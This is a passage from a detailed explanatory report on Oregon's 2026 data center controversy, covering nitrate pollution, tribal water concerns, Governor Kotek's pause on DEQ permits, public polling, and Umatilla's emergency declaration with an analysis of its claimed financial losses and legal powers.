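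Neither list has a category for data centers. Richerson's data came from 2004 to 2007, before Amazon had a data center running in the area, so the figures can't rule out a contribution from data centers since then. Nitrate pollution has since become worse, according to a newer DEQ analysis reported in *Oregon’s nitrate ground pollution became notably worse in past 10 years* (Haas, 2025). Most of the data centers went up over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that they contributed.

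Critics argue that data centers concentrate nitrate in the water they use by evaporating some of it. Lay, of Oregon Rural Action, gave an example in a radio interview, *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon* (Hernandez, 2026). In July 2025, the city water entering an Amazon data center in Boardman contained 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter. In August, the water coming out contained about five times as much. Lay acknowledged that the two samples may not have been of the same water.

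Evaporation alone could account for the increase. Portland State University (2026) assumed in a draft policy paper that 80 percent of the water a data center withdraws evaporates. All the nitrate would then stay in the remaining 20 percent, at five times the original concentration. In Boardman that would be about 21 milligrams per liter, twice the drinking water limit. The water could therefore leave in a worse state, as Lay says, even if Amazon is right that it adds no nitrate.

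The total amount of nitrate matters more for the groundwater than the concentration, and it appears to be small. If all the water Amazon withdrew in Oregon in 2025 had contained as much nitrate as Boardman's supply, it would have held about 8,600 pounds of nitrogen, enough to fertilize roughly 45 acres of corn at the rates in studies that Richerson cites. The groundwater management area covers 352,000 acres. The true amount of nitrogen would be lower if much of the water came from the Columbia, as it does in Hermiston, and higher if some sites used more polluted water.

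The Port of Morrow collects wastewater from food processors and data centers and sends it to farms, where it irrigates and fertilizes crops. Baumhardt (2026) reported in *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* that nitrate-laden wastewater also goes into Amazon's cooling systems at the port, comes out more concentrated and ends up on fields.

How much nitrogen reaches the groundwater depends on how much wastewater the port spreads and when. Growing crops can take up the nitrogen, but more of it seeps down in winter. Richerson assumed that relatively little would leach from these fields because DEQ's permits limited the amounts. The port has since broken those limits more than 2,000 times, by the agency's count in OPB's *Oregon DEQ again fines Port of Morrow for wastewater violations* (2025). In January 2025, Kotek also used an emergency order to let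 the port spread some wastewater out of season. The share from wastewater is therefore probably higher than the 2011 estimate, but even if it had doubled, farming would still be by far the largest source.

Amazon agreed in March 2026 to pay $20.5 million to settle its part of a lawsuit by Morrow County residents who can't drink their well water. The company admitted no guilt and said it wanted to avoid a long court case. Its spokesperson said the groundwater problems began "long before we opened our data centers." The settlement doesn't establish how much of the nitrate in the groundwater, if any, came from Amazon's data centers.

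### The Umatilla tribes and Amazon's water use

The Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation have treaty rights to fish along the Columbia and on land they ceded to the United States, where many of the data centers stand. Lisa Ganuelas, a member of their governing board, told the governor's committee in May 2026 that companies and governments were choosing sites and signing contracts with too little transparency for the tribes to plan their own water and energy supply. In *Statement of Lisa Ganuelas* (2026), she also objected to fan noise, waste heat and contaminants in the water, and warned against further harm to the water that salmon need. She asked for formal consultation between governments, and the tribes did not consider the committee's meetings to be such consultation.

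Eric Quaempts, the tribes' natural resources director, urged cities in March to decide how much of their water should go to data centers and how much they would need for other uses. The tribes have a direct part in Umatilla's decision. They own the Columbia River intake that the city wants to enlarge for the data centers, according to ConstructConnect (2025), and the project would also send some of the tribes' water to a wildlife refuge.

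Amazon responds that it needs very little water. Beau Schilz, who works on water strategy at Amazon Web Services, told the committee that the company cools its Oregon data centers with outside air alone for about 93 percent of the year. A full campus of the latest design uses about 22 million gallons annually. Morgan (2026) calculated that 100 acres of commercial crops near Hermiston take 81.5 million gallons from the aquifer. At that rate, Amazon's Oregon data centers together withdrew about as much water in 2025 as 300 acres of crops, which supports the company's claim that it uses less than local farms do.

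Amazon uses almost all of its water from June to August, when rivers are low and salmon most need cool water. Hermiston's answer is to pump treated river water into the aquifer in winter and draw on it in summer, with Amazon helping to pay. Amazon has also worked with the Umatilla tribes and others to lease water rights on Birch Creek, and says this leaves about 325 million gallons a year in the stream. That is more than the company withdrew statewide in 2025, but it doesn't replace the water where the data centers take it.

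Cooling with air alone would save water, but Ganuelas pointed out that it takes far more electricity. That also affects salmon, because much of the region's power comes from dams. Dam operators let some water past the turbines to help young fish downstream. Golightly and Sheets (2026) warned the committee on behalf of the Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission that a power emergency can eliminate such protections.

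## How Oregon came to pause the permits, January to October 2026

At the start of 2026, Kotek wanted Oregon to keep attracting data centers, but on better terms. By October, she had put most new projects on hold.

On 20 January she announced the seven-member Data Center Advisory Committee, which includes Umatilla County commissioner Dan Dorran, according to Northeast Oregon Now's *Dorran to serve on Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. The committee's written charge, the State of Oregon's *Oregon Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee* (2026), called for rules that would let the state "strategically pursue economic development opportunities." It also listed siting criteria that Oregon needed "before further development occurs." The committee could only advise. Co-chair Margi Hoffmann told a meeting on 4 August that a moratorium, a temporary legal stop on new development, "was not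 our charge," as VanderHart (2026) reported in *Oregonians are extremely skeptical of data centers, new polling suggests*.

### A tax bill that changed direction

Kotek's economic bill for the 2026 session, House Bill 4084, would have made the tax breaks in enterprise zones more generous. The standard exemption lasts three years, and a zone's sponsor could extend it by up to two more. The bill would have raised that limit to ten, according to the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office's *Revenue Impact of Proposed Legislation* (2026). Critics called the bill a boon for data centers, which were already saving more than $400 million a year in Oregon.

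On 2 March Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, proposed excluding new data centers from the bill's expanded tax benefits, as the Portland Tribune reported in *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026). Kotek had opposed such a restriction but supported it after a backlash. Both chambers passed the amended bill that week, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy (2026), and it took effect on 5 June.

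The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine described the law's effects in *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). New data centers can't get enterprise zone exemptions until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session ends, which could be fall 2027 or later. Companies with approved exemptions keep them, even for buildings they haven't finished. New data centers can still apply to the Strategic Investment Program, which the law did not change.

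The bar applies to only one of the state's enterprise zone programs, according to Nanguneri (2026) in *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan*, so it may not cover every enterprise zone exemption. Umatilla's agreements with Amazon run for 15 years and depend on the county's rural status, so they appear to use a different program from the standard one. Companies could still build under the law, which affected only what they would pay in tax.

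### Hillsboro and Salem

Hillsboro, a technology center west of Portland, was the first Oregon city to adopt a data center moratorium. It has 35 data centers, more than any other city in the state. On 27 July its council voted unanimously to stop accepting land-use applications for data centers and battery storage sites for 120 days. The council can extend the moratorium for another 120 days, according to *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium* (Bartholomew, 2026).

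Hillsboro's moratorium exempted existing data centers and any project whose owner had already applied. At least seven more sites were under construction or seeking permits at the time. Mayor Beach Pace said the city had given only a day's notice of the meeting so that companies couldn't rush in applications. The county chamber of commerce wanted the council to wait for the governor's committee, and three unions representing electricians, carpenters and other workers also opposed the moratorium.

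Residents of Salem, the state capital, learned in late July that California developers planned a $5 billion data center there, partly on 32 acres that the state had agreed to sell. Kotek canceled the sale on 30 July, but it was unclear whether this would stop the project, according to Dake's *Oregon Gov. Kotek stops state from selling land for Salem data center* (2026). The developers still submitted plans for a data center on private land shortly before the Salem council met to consider its own moratorium, according to News From The States' *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026). Hillsboro had wanted to avoid this kind of rush.

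The following week Kotek endorsed local moratoriums. "Local governments are doing the right thing," she said in *Governor Kotek Supports Moratoriums on Data Center Development*, published by the Oregon Governor's Office. Her endorsement had no legal effect and could matter only where the local government wanted fewer data centers, whereas Umatilla and Hermiston wanted more. The same week, four Democratic legislators called for a three-year statewide moratorium on large data centers, but they could not introduce a bill until the 2027 session.

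### The rally and the state-land pause

On 8 September opponents of data centers rallied outside the Capitol in Salem. The organizers included Oregon Rural Action and Columbia Riverkeeper, both of which work in the Lower Umatilla Basin. They wanted a three-year statewide pause, and people in the crowd shouted for Kotek to declare a state of emergency to stop data center development. Six weeks later Umatilla's council declared an emergency in response to the state's pause on data center permits.

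Kotek joined the rally and said for the first time that she supported a statewide moratorium, which she wanted the legislature to pass in 2027. She wanted it to last until Oregon could be sure that data centers would be built "on our terms," as KLCC reported in *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium*. She did not commit to a three-year moratorium.

She also announced the state-land pause, which required every state agency to stop work on unapproved requests to buy, lease or rent state property for a data center, or to obtain an easement, right-of-way or land-use permit on that property. The pause runs through 1 July 2027 unless the governor or legislature changes it, according to *Governor Kotek Pauses Work on Requests for State Land*, from the Oregon Governor's Office.

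Kotek's chief of staff gave agencies until 14 September to report any pending requests, according to Willamette Week's *Kotek Pauses All Consideration of State Land for Data Centers* (2026). The pause seems to have affected few projects, if any. By mid-October her office said no agency was considering a data center on state property, although some agencies might have dropped requests because of the pause.

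### Why eastern Oregon expected little to change

Morrow County officials told Sierra in September that Kotek's announcements probably wouldn't slow the projects planned near Boardman. Tamra Mabbott, the county planner, didn't think any of them involved state land. David Sykes, who chairs the county commissioners, said the state could do what it liked with its own property but that local governments made the decisions about private land. Even Doherty, who had traveled to Salem to speak at the rally, doubted the order would have any effect in Morrow County.

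They had good reason to think so. If Amazon had been planning a new campus on private land near Umatilla that September, none of the measures the state or the cities had taken by then would have prevented it.

| Measure | Effect on a new campus on private land near Umatilla |
|---|---|
| House Bill 4084 | It might lose a tax exemption, depending on the program |
| Hillsboro's moratorium | None |
| Canceled land sale in Salem | None |
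| Kotek's support for local moratoriums | None unless the city or county adopted one |
| State-land pause | None unless the project needed state property, such as an easement for a pipe or power line |

However, Sykes's distinction between state and private land left out the air permit that a hyperscale campus needs from DEQ wherever it is built. Amazon's next site near Boardman was still waiting for one.

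### The letter of 9 October

On Friday, 9 October, Kotek wrote to Leah Feldon, the director of DEQ, who had sent her an update on the agency's air permitting. OPB obtained the exchange from the governor's office. Kotek's letter told DEQ to pause three kinds of work:

- air pollution permits for new or expanding data centers;
- water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers;
- applications from cities and counties to renew or modify their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers.

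The third item closes a way around the second, because data centers in Umatilla and some other cities discharge their wastewater under the city's permit. Umatilla could still serve a new data center whose wastewater met the permit's existing terms. If the data center needed different terms, the city would have to apply for them, and DEQ would have to reject the application.

The pause ends on 1 July 2027, according to *Amazon Says Thousands of Oregon Jobs Are on the Line* (McNamara, 2026). Kotek wrote that it would give her time to "evaluate and digest recommendations" from her committee and make room for reforms in the 2027 session. Legislators meet from January, so they have about six months to act before the pause ends.

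The committee had promised an analysis of the costs and benefits of data centers by mid-September and a final report by October. Instead it published 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions" in September and postponed its recommendations to the end of the year. If it had kept to its schedule, Kotek would have had the report around the time she wrote the letter. The delay makes her stated reason more credible, but it doesn't explain why DEQ could not keep judging applications under the existing rules in the meantime.

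DEQ still does some work on these permits during the pause. Antony Sparrow, an agency spokesperson, told OPB in November that staff keep working on a draft permit until it is ready for public comment, then stop.

The pause therefore delays some projects more than others. A company that applied in October 2026 might lose little time if DEQ needed until the following summer to prepare a draft anyway. A project already at the comment stage, as Amazon's site near Boardman was, could lose almost nine months. DEQ could also end the pause with many drafts ready for comment, which would let construction pick up quickly unless the legislature had changed the law.

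### Why it works almost like a moratorium

Oregon has no law against building a data center, and the letter didn't create one. Cities can still annex land, zone it for data centers and approve their plans. Existing data centers can keep running. Companies that already have their DEQ permits can presumably keep building, as can owners of data centers too small to need them.

Hyperscale projects have no such alternative. OPB concluded that without new permits, most of them could not go ahead on public or private land. An article by Alex Baumhardt of the Oregon Capital Chronicle, which The Corvallis Advocate republished as *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium on New Data* (2026), reached the same conclusion in its headline. The qualification "in effect" is important because the letter controls what DEQ does, and builders are blocked because they need permits from DEQ.

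New York had used a similar method in July, when its governor's Executive Order No. 62 suspended work on certain environmental permits for data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause*, 2026). New York's pause lasts until state officials finish an environmental study, while Oregon's has a fixed end date. No one has reported a minimum size for the data centers Oregon's pause covers, although some smaller ones are unaffected because they don't need a permit.

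Oregon's pauses also end at different times. DEQ could resume issuing permits in July 2027 while House Bill 4084 still excluded new data centers from the enterprise zone program. A company would then have to choose whether to build without the program's tax exemption, seek another tax break, or wait a few more months.

### Kotek's claim that she couldn't impose a ban

In August, Daily Tidings accurately reported in *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (2026) that Kotek had said current law did not allow a statewide ban. Her office said in a statement that "the state lacks authority to enact a statewide moratorium," and repeated the claim in its September announcement with the word "currently." Neither statement cited a law.

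Daily Tidings also wrote that Kotek had referred the question of a statewide ban to her committee, but that is doubtful. In her statement, Kotek said only that local pauses should last until she and the legislature could consider the committee's findings, and Hoffmann had just said that a moratorium was outside the committee's charge.

The October letter is hard to reconcile with some of Kotek's earlier statements. At the rally, she described the state-land pause as "what I can do right now under Oregon law." A month later, although the law had not changed, she took a much broader step.

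She may have been distinguishing between a ban and a refusal to issue permits. She might lack the power to forbid a company to build on its own land but still be able to direct a state agency's work. That explanation fits her August statement well but the September rally less well, since she would already have been able to direct DEQ by then. Perhaps her lawyers hadn't yet considered the permits, or perhaps she thought the step too drastic at the time. Whether a governor can suspend a whole class of permit applications is a separate legal question, which the city and county took to court in November.

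### What the polls asked

The clearest evidence of public opinion before the pause comes from DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026). DHM Research, a nonpartisan polling firm near Portland, paid for the survey itself and questioned 600 registered voters from 23 to 28 July, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. Sixty-six percent supported a proposal to "place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction," including 49 percent who strongly supported it, and 25 percent opposed it.

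The question was about AI data centers, and people in Oregon disagree about how many of the state's data centers fit that description. But respondents didn't seem to like other data centers much better. When DHM asked for their impression of "data centers," without mentioning AI, 71 percent were negative and 21 percent were positive.

The wording of the tax question favored the industry because it mentioned the construction and technology jobs that data centers bring. Even so, 73 percent opposed tax breaks to attract the centers.

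VanderHart reported that 77 percent of Democrats and 51 percent of Republicans supported a halt, though the margin of error is too large to be sure of the Republican majority. Views on tax breaks hardly differed between the Portland area and the rest of the state. This is weak evidence of opinion in Umatilla, however, because DHM's "rest of state" category covers everywhere outside the Portland area and the Willamette Valley. It had about 186 respondents, so only a handful could have come from the towns with Amazon campuses.

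One later news report gave support for a halt as 36 percent. This was evidently a mistake for 66.

DHM also polled likely voters for OPB that fall. Nearly two-thirds favored a temporary ban on data centers, and more than 70 percent opposed having one near their home, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026). These findings probably come from the September survey of 915 likely voters that OPB used for its coverage of the governor's race, which had a margin of error of 3.24 points. Support was roughly the same in both polls, although the other poll was of registered voters and was about AI data centers rather than data centers in general.

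### The governor's race

Kotek was running for a second term against Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator from Canby. In OPB's September survey, Drazan had 47 percent and Kotek 46, including undecided voters who leaned toward either candidate. OPB (2026) reported that 38 percent of likely voters had a favorable opinion of the governor.

Janeen Sollman, a Democratic state senator from Hillsboro, had already lost her May primary over data centers. The winner, Myrna Muñoz, was a newcomer whose campaign drew heavily on opposition to them.

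Drazan attacked Kotek for supporting the tax breaks that had helped bring the industry to Oregon. One of her ads accused Kotek of "rolling out the red carpet" for data centers. The charge had some basis, since Kotek had voted in 2012 for a bill that limited how the state could tax data center companies in enterprise zones, and House Bill 4084 had begun as an expansion of the program.

Drazan's record was no tougher on the industry. She had voted against the POWER Act, a 2025 law that makes data centers served by the largest electric utilities pay for the costs they create. In late August she still supported enterprise zones and opposed an "arbitrary moratorium," Nanguneri reported. By mid-October she too favored a moratorium on new data centers, so Umatilla's officials could not expect either major candidate to campaign for their side.

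DHM's July poll suggests one reason Kotek was vulnerable. When the firm asked which party was more likely to favor a temporary halt, 58 percent of voters named the Democrats and 17 percent the Republicans. Yet Kotek, the state's leading Democrat, didn't call for a statewide moratorium until September. John Horvick of DHM told Nanguneri that it was "basic blocking and tackling" to portray an opponent as the one who brought in data centers.

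Kotek paused the permits less than four weeks before the election. The timing is consistent with an attempt to win votes, but it doesn't prove that was her motive. The day before the letter, OPB reported in *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor's race* (2026) that she was ahead in public polling for the first time, but the race was still close.

Election pressure very likely helped move Kotek toward a moratorium between August and September, but the case that it explains the letter itself is weaker, because she paused the permits quietly. She did not announce the pause before her final debate with Drazan on 13 October, although it would have been an obvious answer to the attacks. Oregon Rural Action made the letter public that day. Kotek may have expected it to come out, or preferred not to provoke the construction unions during a campaign.

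### The first reactions

Amazon objected at once. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president for public policy at Amazon Web Services, said the state had acted "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement" with the workers, businesses and local governments the pause would affect. Kellogg said it would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones, halt billions of dollars in planned investment and reduce an important source of revenue for many communities.

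The complaint about process seems fair, since the letter came without a public announcement. The losses are harder to judge. Kellogg didn't say in the statement which projects the company would cancel. A pause of less than nine months would postpone most of the jobs and investment rather than eliminate them, unless Amazon took its projects to another state or the legislature followed with a longer moratorium. A delay can still be costly to a construction worker who was counting on the next building, or to a city that has budgeted for its payments.

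Oregon Rural Action, which campaigns for a three-year moratorium, welcomed the letter but had wanted more. The group said the pause could delay Amazon's site near Boardman, where 700 people had signed a petition for a hearing on the air permit. Lay expected data center development to stop until the legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be." He told OPB that pausing permits was not enough and that Oregon needed new laws on the industry's water and power use and its non-disclosure agreements with local governments.

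## The council's vote of 20 October 2026 and the losses it claimed

Umatilla's council considered the permit pause on the evening of Tuesday, 20 October, a week after Kotek's letter became public. Five of the six councilors voted for Resolution No. 15-2027, which declared the emergency. Details of the meeting come from press reports, mainly OPB's coverage and Heatmap News' *A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency* (2026).

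### What the council wanted

The resolution calls for "immediate reconsideration" of Kotek's directive. It also authorizes the city manager, Dave Stockdale, to work with lawyers and other affected governments on "appropriate administrative and judicial remedies." According to OPB, councilors hoped the declaration would get Kotek to reverse her decision, bring other data center communities to their side, or lead to legal action.

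Heatmap News called the resolution "a clear legal threat". The outlet knew of no other local government that had declared an emergency or threatened to sue over a statewide pause on data center permits. Three weeks later, the city and Umatilla County petitioned a court to restart the permits.

Umatilla had some support nearby. The county commissioners voted unanimously to seek legal guidance on the directive, and officials elsewhere in eastern and central Oregon told OPB that the pause had blindsided them. But near Portland, Hillsboro's officials welcomed the push to slow development. The council in neighboring North Plains voted unanimously to start the process for a permanent ban, Megaw reported. North Plains had once considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers to raise tax revenue, but dropped the idea after residents opposed it.

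Kotek did not reverse the pause. Her office said in a statement that Oregonians expected "thoughtful, responsible decisions about data center development."

### The case for acting early

Stockdale argued in a written report that the city should be able to act before companies abandon their investments, people lose jobs or important services suffer. Before the vote, Stockdale told councilors that the pause put millions of dollars in tax revenue at risk. Other staff said that the city's reserves were healthy, but that the pause could complicate the police station bond and delay the city's master plan.

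The city has a good reason not to wait, because a data center makes most of its payments only after it has an occupancy permit. If a company dropped a project in October 2026, the city might not notice the missing money until 2028 or later. By then the pause would be over, and a successful challenge to it would not bring the project back. But a city could use the same argument to declare an emergency over almost any state decision that might discourage a developer, so the argument's strength depends on the evidence that companies are likely to leave.

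Few residents came to the meeting, a turnout OPB described as normal for eastern Oregon. Two people raised concerns about data centers and a third supported the declaration, too few to show what the city as a whole thought. Mary Cahill partly accepted the case for growth, saying "if we're not growing, we're dying," but worried that the city relied too heavily on the industry's money.

### The four projects

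Umatilla had four data center projects in progress. Megaw, citing local reporting, wrote on 1 November that one was about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another was halfway through, and two were still under contract, but didn't name the companies. All four projects were apparently still active three weeks after Kotek's letter, which is some evidence against the fear that developers would leave at once.

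Heatmap News gave a much larger number, more than 20 projects operating or under development in Umatilla, about a fifth of the state's data centers. In July, Ehrlich had counted only seven in the city, three of them in development. Heatmap News may have counted individual buildings or included data centers elsewhere in Umatilla County.

DEQ stops work only when a draft permit is ready for public comment, so the pause is most likely to delay the most advanced project. The project at the halfway point could spend much of the pause preparing its draft permit. The two under contract might not have reached the comment stage before July 2027 even without the pause.

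Those two may still be the easiest for the city to lose, because their developers have presumably spent the least and could build elsewhere at little cost. House Bill 4084 had already barred new data centers from some enterprise zone exemptions, so the two may also be missing a tax break regardless of the permit pause. If either withdrew, it would be hard to tell whether the pause or the tax change was responsible.

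### What the city said it could lose

OPB reported the city's two main estimates of its losses: $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure. Megaw described the other losses the city warned of. The amount for homeowners comes from the city's earlier estimate for the police station bond.

| What the city said was at risk | Amount | What could happen to it |
|---|---|---|
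| Tax payments from data centers | $2.5 million a year | Delay, or loss if projects are canceled |
| Water infrastructure paid for by developers | About $12 million, once | Cancellation |
| Homeowners' tax relief tied to the police station bond | About $35 a year for the median residential taxpayer | Delay |
| Parks, streets and other public services | No separate figure | Delay |
| Revenue for the county and for school, fire, hospital and other districts | No separate figure | Delay |

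The city's estimate of $2.5 million is believable, provided that all four new campuses are eventually built on terms similar to those in the Sabey agreement or Amazon's 2022 agreement. The city would receive at least $500,000 a year from each campus under the Sabey terms, or $2 million in all. It would receive at least $4 million in all under Amazon's terms, so the estimate is toward the lower end of the range.

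The $12 million is harder to judge. The city would not lose money it already has, but it would have to pay for any of the work that residents still needed. Some of the work may be necessary only because the data centers use a lot of water on hot days, so the net loss could be well under $12 million.

The sums are small for homeowners. Umatilla has roughly 6,250 residents outside the prison. If the average household has three people, giving each household $35 a year in relief would cost about $73,000 a year. A city with healthy reserves could probably cover that for a while.

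The bond could cost homeowners more if growth is slower than the city assumed. The repayments are fixed, so everyone's rate goes up if there is less property to spread them across. If the property backing the bond were worth a fifth less than planned, the average rate would rise from 27 cents per $1,000 of value to about 34 cents, and the median homeowner's yearly share would rise from $35 to about $44.

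The other local governments would lose different amounts. Under the existing agreements, the county gets as much of the floor-space payment as the city does, so it could also lose about $2.5 million a year. The school district gets a fixed fee of roughly $60,000 to $85,000 a year from each campus. Four campuses would bring it about $240,000 to $340,000 a year, plus its share of the tax on a fixed part of each property's value. The hospital district could lose less in regular income, although Sabey agreed to give $1 million toward its new clinic.

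### Money the city has and money it expects

The pause lets existing data centers keep operating, so it doesn't threaten the payments they already make. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, the city expected about $6.2 million from them in place of ordinary taxes. An extra $2.5 million a year would increase that income by about 40 percent.

The city had also expected about $2.5 million that year from the two facilities already in the enterprise zone, revenue that the pause does not affect. The $2.5 million in the October estimate can therefore be a loss from the pause only if it refers to new data centers.

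This explains why, as Megaw noted, declaring a financial emergency did not mean the city faced an immediate budget shortfall. Stockdale also ruled out bankruptcy, according to *Oregon city declares 'state of emergency' after statewide ban* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article.

The harm from a delay depends on whether a government has already made plans for the money. After the Sabey agreement in 2023, county commissioner Dan Dorran would not name projects that data center taxes might pay for, saying in the Bend Bulletin's *New data center planned for Northeast Oregon* that the county "does not spend dollars until we get them." A county that follows that rule may have to postpone new projects when a payment arrives late, but it won't have to cut existing services.

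Umatilla has been less cautious with the police station bond. It promised homeowners tax relief that depends partly on developers' payments, and it has to repay the bond whether or not the new data centers open on time. Cahill's worry about spending applies more to commitments like this one than to the everyday budget.

In late November, leaders in neighboring Hermiston were considering a new $60 million pool, which they intended to fund with money from Amazon's data centers, according to OPB's *Hermiston mulls turning data center boom into $60M pool project* (2026). The permit pause evidently had not convinced them that this money would soon run out.

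### What a delay would cost

The pause runs for 265 days, from 9 October 2026 to 1 July 2027. At $2.5 million a year, the loss over that period would be about $1.8 million. If the effects lasted two years, the loss would be $5 million.

The city's General Fund budget was about $21 million in 2025–26. Losing $1.8 million would equal about 9 percent of that, and losing $2.5 million in each of two years would equal about 12 percent a year. A $2.5 million loss is less than 2 percent of the city's total budget of $143 million, but much of that total is for construction. It is also about $400 a year for each resident outside the prison.

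The new data centers are not paying the city anything yet, so these percentages describe an increase in income that the city would miss, not a cut it would have to make to services. Most of the loss would come after the pause, in the years when the buildings would otherwise have begun to pay, because few of them, if any, could have opened by July 2027 even without Kotek's letter.

The claimed losses also include payments that would only be delayed. Under the existing agreements, the tax exemption lasts 15 years from the time a campus goes into service, as do the payments. A campus that opened two years late would start and finish paying two years late, so the city's loss would come from waiting for the money.

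If the new data centers paid $2.5 million a year for 15 years, the total would be $37.5 million. If money a year from now is worth 4 percent less to the city than money today, those payments would be worth about $28 million at the time the data centers were due to open.

| What happens to the projects | Payments missed by the end of the delay | Loss after counting later payments |
|---|---|---|
| They open 265 days late | $1.8 million | About $0.8 million |
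| They open two years late | $5 million | About $2.1 million |
| Companies cancel them all | Not applicable | About $28 million |

Canceling the projects would cost the city about 13 times as much as delaying them for two years. If the pause raised the chance that all four would be canceled by 10 percentage points, the expected loss would be about $2.8 million, more than the cost of a certain two-year delay.

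This is the best argument for the city's alarm, but it depends on a probability that nobody has publicly estimated. The $28 million is also close to a worst case. If a company left, the city might find another buyer for the site and would not have to provide water and other services to a data center that was never built.

### Why the effects could outlast the pause

The city said the effects could last two years or longer, according to Megaw, even though the pause is due to end after less than nine months. This is partly because a permit comes early in a long process. When DEQ resumes work, it will still have to take public comments on each draft and make a decision. If several companies have drafts pending, some may have to wait their turn.

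Construction then takes years. ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight* reported that crews at Sabey's campus in Umatilla have been blasting and stockpiling rock since spring 2026, and that the company expects the first of two data halls to go online in April 2028. That would be more than four and a half years after the county commissioners approved the tax agreement. It isn't clear whether this campus is one of the four projects.

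A project that starts nine months late could also finish nine months late, so the long construction time doesn't by itself turn a nine-month pause into a two-year delay. The delay grows if the company loses its place in a contractor's schedule, sends equipment to another site, or waits for a permit before ordering anything. A large company with projects in many states can easily do any of these things.

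Developers also can't be sure that the restrictions will end in July. By October both major candidates for governor supported a moratorium, which the legislature could pass in 2027. A company that expected a longer moratorium might stop spending on a site well before any law passed. The city's estimate of a delay of two years or more is therefore plausible, but reversing Kotek's October letter would not remove the part of that delay caused by the possibility of new legislation.

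### The $5 billion headline

A week after the vote, the page title of Udinmwen's TechRadar article gave a far larger figure. It said that the moratorium "threatens $5B in private funding" and that this had pushed Umatilla into an emergency. The origin of the figure is unclear, and it is not one of the two main estimates that OPB attributed to the city.

There are a few possible explanations for the figure. Developers had proposed a $5 billion data center in Salem, but that site was about 200 miles from Umatilla, and the dispute in Salem began before the permit pause. Amazon had warned that the pause would halt billions of dollars in planned investment across Oregon, which McNamara also reported, and someone may have turned that warning into a specific number. The November court petition gave a different figure, $1.2 billion, for investment under negotiation in the city and county.

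The four projects could plausibly total $5 billion. Amazon has spent roughly $1 billion per building in eastern Oregon, so $5 billion would cover about five buildings. If each had 250,000 square feet, the city's half of the floor-space payment would be about $3.1 million a year, not far from the $2.5 million the city claimed.

The $5 billion in the headline is data center investment, not city revenue. Most of it would go to the companies that make servers and other equipment, and to builders, many of them from outside Umatilla. The figure is 2,000 times the annual loss in tax payments that the city claimed.

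## What a local state of emergency allows under Oregon law

A local state of emergency is a formal finding by a city or county that an emergency exists in its territory. It lets local officials organize their own response, but Oregon's emergency law gives authority over state agencies only to the governor. Umatilla's declaration therefore could not make DEQ issue a permit or force Kotek to withdraw her directive.

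### How the law defines an emergency

The rules are in chapter 401 of the Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statute* (2025). Section 401.025 defines an emergency as any event or circumstance, natural or "human created," that does widespread harm or threatens to. The harm can be deaths, injuries, damage to property, human suffering or "financial loss."

The council declared its emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss," a phrase so close to the statutory definition that its drafter was almost certainly working from the statute. Because the definition covers threats, the city did not have to show that it had already lost money. The definition also sets no minimum dollar amount and doesn't specify how many people must share a loss for it to be widespread.

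### Who can declare an emergency, and for how long

Section 401.309 lets a city council or county commission declare an emergency by ordinance (a local law) or by resolution (a formal decision that is usually simpler to adopt). Umatilla's council used a resolution and did not need approval from the county or the state.

Cities can also adopt emergency procedures in advance. In neighboring Hermiston, the city manager can declare an emergency after making a reasonable effort to contact the councilors. Under the City of Hermiston's *Chapter 30*, the manager then notifies the county, and the council considers within seven days whether to ratify the declaration. This suits a fire or flood, when there may be no time to call a meeting, whereas Umatilla's council had 11 days between Kotek's letter and its vote.

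State law sets no maximum length for a local emergency, but the declaration must limit it to the period when the conditions that prompted it exist or are likely to continue. If the condition in Umatilla is the permit pause, the emergency should end by 1 July 2027, unless Kotek extends the pause. But according to Megaw, the city expects the effects to last two years or longer, so it could argue that the threat of financial loss will outlast the pause.

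### What the city can do with the declaration

Most of the powers in chapter 401 are for managing disasters. A city can sign contracts and take on obligations needed to respond to an emergency. After declaring an emergency, it can also authorize an official to order evacuations, but only when public safety or the emergency work requires them.

A declaration doesn't bring the city any new money. The city can budget for an emergency management agency and levy property taxes to pay for it, but it has to follow the ordinary legal procedures.

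A declaration also does not give a city a new kind of authority. *Chapter 2.20* of one Oregon city's code lets the city administrator use "all police powers vested in the city" during an emergency. The city already has these general powers to protect health, safety and welfare, but the emergency allows one official to use them quickly.

Reporters quoted two provisions of Umatilla's resolution. One calls on Kotek to reconsider, and the other permits Stockdale to pursue legal remedies. Neither uses the disaster powers, and the council could probably have approved both in an ordinary resolution.

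| Action | Can the city do it? | Does it need a declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Record its view that the pause threatens the city | Yes | No, but a declaration makes the finding more formal |
| Ask Kotek to reconsider | Yes | No |
| Hire lawyers and go to court | Yes | No |
| Order an evacuation | Yes, if the emergency requires it | Yes |
| Ask the governor to declare an emergency | Only through the county | The statute doesn't require one |
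| Make DEQ resume work on permits | No | A declaration makes no difference |

The city could argue that its legal costs are emergency spending. Chapter 401 defines emergency services broadly, to include damage assessment, fiscal management and efforts to "prevent" or "minimize" an emergency, and a lawsuit against the pause might fit that definition. The argument would matter only if the city wanted to avoid an ordinary rule on spending or contracts, and there is no report that it has tried.

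In practice, the declaration is probably most useful as a record of the harm the city expects and as a way to publicize it. The city's lawyers can cite that record, though a judge would not have to accept the council's estimates. The declaration also attracted far more attention than a letter to the governor would have.

### Why it doesn't bind DEQ or the governor

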